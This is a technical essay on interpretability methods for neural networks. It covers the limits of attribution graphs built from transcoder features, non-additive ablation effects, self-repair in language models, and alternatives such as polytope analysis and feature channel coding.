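Feature-level circuit graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they don't explain how the model computes them. When "Aunt" appears again in a text that has mentioned Aunt Sally, the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this omission made their graphs "essentially useless".

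The graphs represent reconstruction error as nodes with outgoing edges but no incoming ones. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token and a normalized error of about 11.5 percent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 30 million features, 235 active per token and 21.7 percent. In an example graph for a prompt about interviews with patent examiners, the researchers could trace only 61 percent of the influence on the output back to the prompt's tokens. For a garbled malware request, almost all the nodes at the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't tell from the graph what had triggered the model's refusal.

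### Hidden features have no node

The antipodal pair shows what a graph omits even when there is no reconstruction error. Suppose a graph has the exact values of both features, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.6$, and treats the two outputs as later features with a threshold at zero.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of feature 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Contribution of feature 2 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
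| Readout | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Node in the graph | Yes | No |
| Change if we delete feature 1 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

The graph contains output 1 and its two incoming edges, which correctly add up to 0.4. The edge from feature 1 has a strength of 1, but deleting feature 1 lowers output 1 by only 0.4. The deletion also brings back output 2, which has no node in the graph. Deleting feature 2 instead raises output 1 by 0.6, as its edge predicts.

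An edge can also understate the effect of an ablation, because a JumpReLU's output drops abruptly to zero when its input falls below the threshold. Suppose a transcoder feature has a threshold of 0.4 and a readout of 0.41, of which another feature contributes 0.02. Deleting that contribution leaves a readout of 0.39, so the feature's value falls from 0.41 to zero, a drop about 20 times the strength of the edge. With an ordinary ReLU, the drop can't exceed the contribution. The transcoder therefore introduces sudden changes that the original network may not have.

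Ameisen and colleagues discuss inactive features as a limitation of their method, with an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for familiar people and things suppress the model's "can't answer" features. To explain why the model invents facts about someone, researchers need to know what switched the "can't answer" features off, but a graph of active features omits those features. The researchers found them by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the made-up "Michael Batkin" and looking at features active in either. This works when someone already suspects what the missing feature is and can write a prompt that activates it. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for making attribution graphs, also starts from the features with non-zero values.

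When there is no such suspicion, Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for inactive features that are one ablation away from being active. This search would find output 2 in the antipodal pair, but it would miss a feature that two others each suppress on their own. If a feature adds 0.6 to its own readout and two others each subtract 1, the readout is −1.4. Deleting one of the two raises it to −0.4, which is still below zero, so the feature appears only if both are deleted.

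Finding such cases requires testing pairs of features. With about a hundred active features per token, a ten-token prompt has about 1,000 active features and 500,000 pairs. Each pair can have a different interaction term for every later feature, and those terms change depending on which other features are active. Including them in a graph would improve its predictions of joint ablations but make it unreadable.

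### What the perturbation tests cover

Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by changing features in the original model. In their case studies, they usually set a group of features to the negative of its normal value, because setting it to zero often had too little effect on the output. In their acronym example, one group had only a minor effect even when negated, so they had to multiply its value by −5. They suspect that the features they change capture only part of the mechanism. Changes this large can also push other features across thresholds that they wouldn't reach on ordinary inputs.

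Some of these checks could hardly fail, because with the attention patterns fixed, changing a feature has to change the readouts it feeds directly by roughly the amount on its edges. The informative checks test whether the effect continues through later features to the output as the graph predicts.

To measure this more broadly, the researchers ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. They compared each feature's influence on later features, according to the graph, with the change the ablation caused. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good evidence that strong paths in the graph usually correspond to strong effects in the model. But the researchers divided each change by the later feature's original value, so this test can't include features that started at zero. It also didn't distinguish positive effects from negative ones.

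Another test did allow inactive features to switch on. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the version built from transcoder features, then compared the effects on activations. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Agreement was much worse after more layers, especially in the size of the effects. They suspect that the fixed normalization causes the errors in size. They conclude that their graphs predict effects reasonably well a few layers ahead and much less well over longer distances.

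### Removing several features together

The separate effects of features can sum to their joint effect only if their interactions are small. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured these interactions in three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and token, and removed random subsets of them by subtracting their contributions from the activations. They left the rest of the activations unchanged, including the reconstruction error, and measured the model's behaviour on tasks such as subject–verb agreement and recalling facts.

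They then fitted a model that gives each feature one fixed effect and sums these effects. The unexplained share of variation was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, but often small. On subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, for example, the median was 2.2 percent. Adding a term for each pair of features improved the predicted ranking of new subsets in all 18 main comparisons, raising the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. For 16 features, the added terms increased the number of fitted coefficients from 17 to 137.

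An additive fit can miss a large interaction even when it leaves little variation unexplained. In the antipodal pair at $(1, 0.6)$, the best additive fit to output 1 assigns the two features their Shapley values, $+0.7$ and $-0.3$, and leaves only 13 percent of the variation unexplained. Yet the interaction term is $-0.6$, because feature 1 raises the output by 1 when feature 2 is absent and by 0.4 when it is present. The additive fit does well because it averages each feature's effect over both cases, with the other feature present and absent, whereas an ordinary single ablation measures the effect in only one.

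The additive fit failed more clearly when Ma and colleagues steered Llama-3.1 8B's answers to exam questions by adding feature directions to the model. On new combinations of the 16 published steering features they used, the fit left 64 percent of the variation unexplained. Adding pairwise terms reduced this to 39 percent.

Other results from the study favour dictionary features as units for circuits. Randomly rotating the 16 contributions within the space they span left a larger share unexplained in all 18 comparisons. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the unexplained share rose from 2.2 to 12 percent. Removing only half of each contribution also made the effects more additive in eight of nine settings. We would expect this if smaller changes cross fewer thresholds, but almost any smooth curve also looks straighter over a shorter range.

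### Why the effects may not add up

Superposition is only one possible cause of these interactions. The loss function can also cause them, even in a completely linear network. Suppose two features each add 3 to the score of the correct next token, and the only competing token has a score of zero. The loss is 0.002 with both features, 0.049 with one, and 0.693 with neither. Removing either feature alone raises the loss by 0.046, while removing both raises it by 0.691, which is 7.5 times the sum of the two separate increases.

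This complicates a result in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). In some layers, ablating the two strongest French features together raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of the increases from ablating each one separately. On Spanish and Japanese text, the effects were roughly additive. The researchers concluded that features for one language work together. But the effects on Japanese were close to zero, and the features may have supported the same correct tokens on French text, as in the linear example. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar problem within single features. The researchers split each feature's contribution into two perpendicular parts and removed either one part or the whole contribution. Across 50 features in Llama-3.1-8B, removing the whole contributions raised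 the loss by a total of 0.825, while removing the parts separately raised it by a total of 0.727.

Normalization can couple features that don't overlap. Suppose an activation vector has a component of 3 along feature A and 4 along a perpendicular feature B. Its length is 5, so dividing by the length gives B a readout of 0.8. If we delete A, the length falls to 4 and B's readout rises to 1. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes this effect at the end of a transformer, where removing one component can strengthen the contributions that remain. Attribution graphs leave out this effect because they hold the divisors constant, so an ablation in the original model, where they vary, can have effects that the graph doesn't predict.

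Later parts of a network can also compensate for an ablation, an effect researchers call self-repair. The best-known case is in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Three attention heads (separate units within the attention layers) are mainly responsible for predicting the name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the primary and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

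Single ablations on the intact model can't reveal a dormant backup, because removing it has no effect. Gong and colleagues therefore measure how much the effect of removing a head grows once the primary heads are gone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this measure identified the known backups with a score of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score was about 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the primary heads. Normalization doesn't explain the result, since holding it fixed made the backups easier to identify.

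In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that such compensation exists before the ablation. They studied how four language models judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the effect. They gradually moved these neurons' values from those for a true statement to those for a false one, or the reverse, instead of deleting the neurons. Of 81 later units that the neurons could influence, 68 responded in proportion to the change, and 52 of these pushed against the neurons. On this account, an ablation releases a steady opposing force, much as deleting one feature of an antipodal pair releases the other.

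Ahmad and colleagues found that responses were proportional within the range of values that the neurons normally take, and levelled off beyond it. This seems to be evidence against thresholds within the normal range, but it doesn't rule them out, because they fitted their lines to averages over many prompts. If a unit crosses its threshold at a different point on each prompt, the average can change smoothly even though every individual response has a kink. They also found that normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they examined.

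Finally, the interaction may be part of what the network has learned to compute. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Its response depends on both inputs together, so it can't be a sum of separate effects. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98. *PolySAE* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder that can learn such combinations because its decoder has extra terms for pairs and triples of features. One pair combines "coffee" and "star" in texts about Starbucks.

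Training can also discourage interactions between features. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) adds a penalty on interactions when training crosscoders, which are dictionaries shared by several layers. With the penalty, removing the most important feature hurt the model's performance more, and keeping only that feature preserved more of it. This makes single ablations more informative, but penalizing all interactions may also discourage ones the network needs.

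None of these studies isolates superposition as the cause. Some test heads and neurons instead of dictionary features, and the rest don't separate interference from compensation or useful computation. A better test would choose pairs of features that are unrelated in the data, hold normalization and attention fixed, and measure the interaction terms on something other than the loss. It would then check whether the overlap between the features' directions and the distance to a later threshold predict those terms. This test would still depend on the dictionary having found the right features.

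### A graph can be right about one input

Despite these problems, an attribution graph can be accurate about the input it describes. In the antipodal pair at $(1, 0.6)$, output 1 is the sum of $+1$ and $-0.6$. The graph shows the interference present on this input and omits any that absent features might have caused. Readers misinterpret it if they take the edge of $+1$ as the effect of deleting feature 1, or conclude from the missing node that feature 1 has no effect on output 2.

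Ameisen and colleagues claim only that their graphs are "locally valid". They describe finding units and connections that hold on every input as a goal they haven't reached. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) similarly describes the graphs as "partially" revealing the steps behind one output. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, researchers at several other organisations, including EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, have since helped to replicate and extend the method.

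On a narrow task, a local account can sometimes be extended into a more general one. Ameisen and colleagues took 10,000 addition problems with numbers up to 99, kept only the features active on at least ten of them, and examined the virtual weights between these features. Most connections made sense, and they formed a more general version of the circuit for 36 + 59. Restricting the task removed most of the interference because it excluded features for unrelated subjects.

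*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) argues that this kind of explanation is incomplete because circuits from sparse dictionaries show which features influence others on a specific input, but not how the features depend on one another across all inputs, what function the network computes, or how it computes it. A graph for $(1, 0.6)$ supports this criticism because it shows the two contributions to output 1 but not the rule $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, which also applies when the output is zero.

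### Making thresholds part of the description

The polytope view divides a ReLU network's activation space into regions, called polytopes, according to which neurons are on and which are off. Within each polytope, the network is exactly linear. In the antipodal pair, the boundary is at $h = 0$. Deleting feature 2 moves the activation from 0.4 to 1, which is on the same side, so the linear prediction is exact. Deleting feature 1 moves it to −0.6, across the boundary, and the prediction fails. We can therefore trust an edge as long as the deletion keeps the activation in the same polytope.

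Regions are hard to study because there are so many of them. The five thresholds of the pentagon with bias −0.447 divide its plane into 16, and 30 neurons that each depend on a separate dimension create more than a billion. Researchers have therefore measured how densely the boundaries are packed instead of listing regions. In the image classifier InceptionV1, there were more boundaries per unit of distance between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was clearer in later layers. But when researchers scaled up an activation vector, the predicted class often changed where boundaries were sparse. A region also stands for a combination of features, and there is no established way to split it into parts that we can understand separately.

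Parameter decomposition tries to split the network's weights, instead of its activations, into components that each carry out one part of the computation. The original ReLUs stay in place and act on the sum of the components' contributions, so the method doesn't need an encoder with its own thresholds. Ameisen and colleagues say such methods have had initial success in small-scale settings. The main doubt is whether the weights are a sum of parts, as the method assumes, given the earlier examples of a weight and a bias shared between circuits.

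In their theory of feature channel coding, Adler and colleagues instead treat the threshold as part of what a feature computes, and read both the threshold and the rest of the computation from the weights. In one example, a network has to detect whether inputs $x_3$ and $x_6$ are both present. It assigns this feature a code, a small set of neurons such as 4 and 10. Each of these neurons computes the AND with a bias of −1, as in the Universal AND construction.

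Different features can share neurons. Suppose the code for "$x_3$ and $x_6$" is neurons 4 and 10, and the code for "$x_2$ and $x_4$" includes neuron 10 but not neuron 4. If only $x_2$ and $x_3$ are present, neuron 10 turns on even though neither pair is complete. Neuron 4 stays off, so only half of the code for "$x_3$ and $x_6$" is active. Anyone who knows the codes can predict this interference without running the network, even for inputs that never occurred in training.

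Adler and colleagues trained small networks on logical formulas and looked for such codes in the signs of the weights. For formulas that join several "and" conditions with "or", without any "not", they extracted the codes and the complete computation from the weights alone. They did the same for a network trained on a simple one-dimensional vision task. The codes also gave a reason why accuracy breaks down on more complex formulas: the network runs out of room for codes with small overlaps. Nearly all of this evidence comes from networks with one hidden layer and true-or-false inputs. For deeper networks, Adler and colleagues propose separating the codes one layer at a time, but their results are preliminary and cover only small extensions, such as an added embedding layer.
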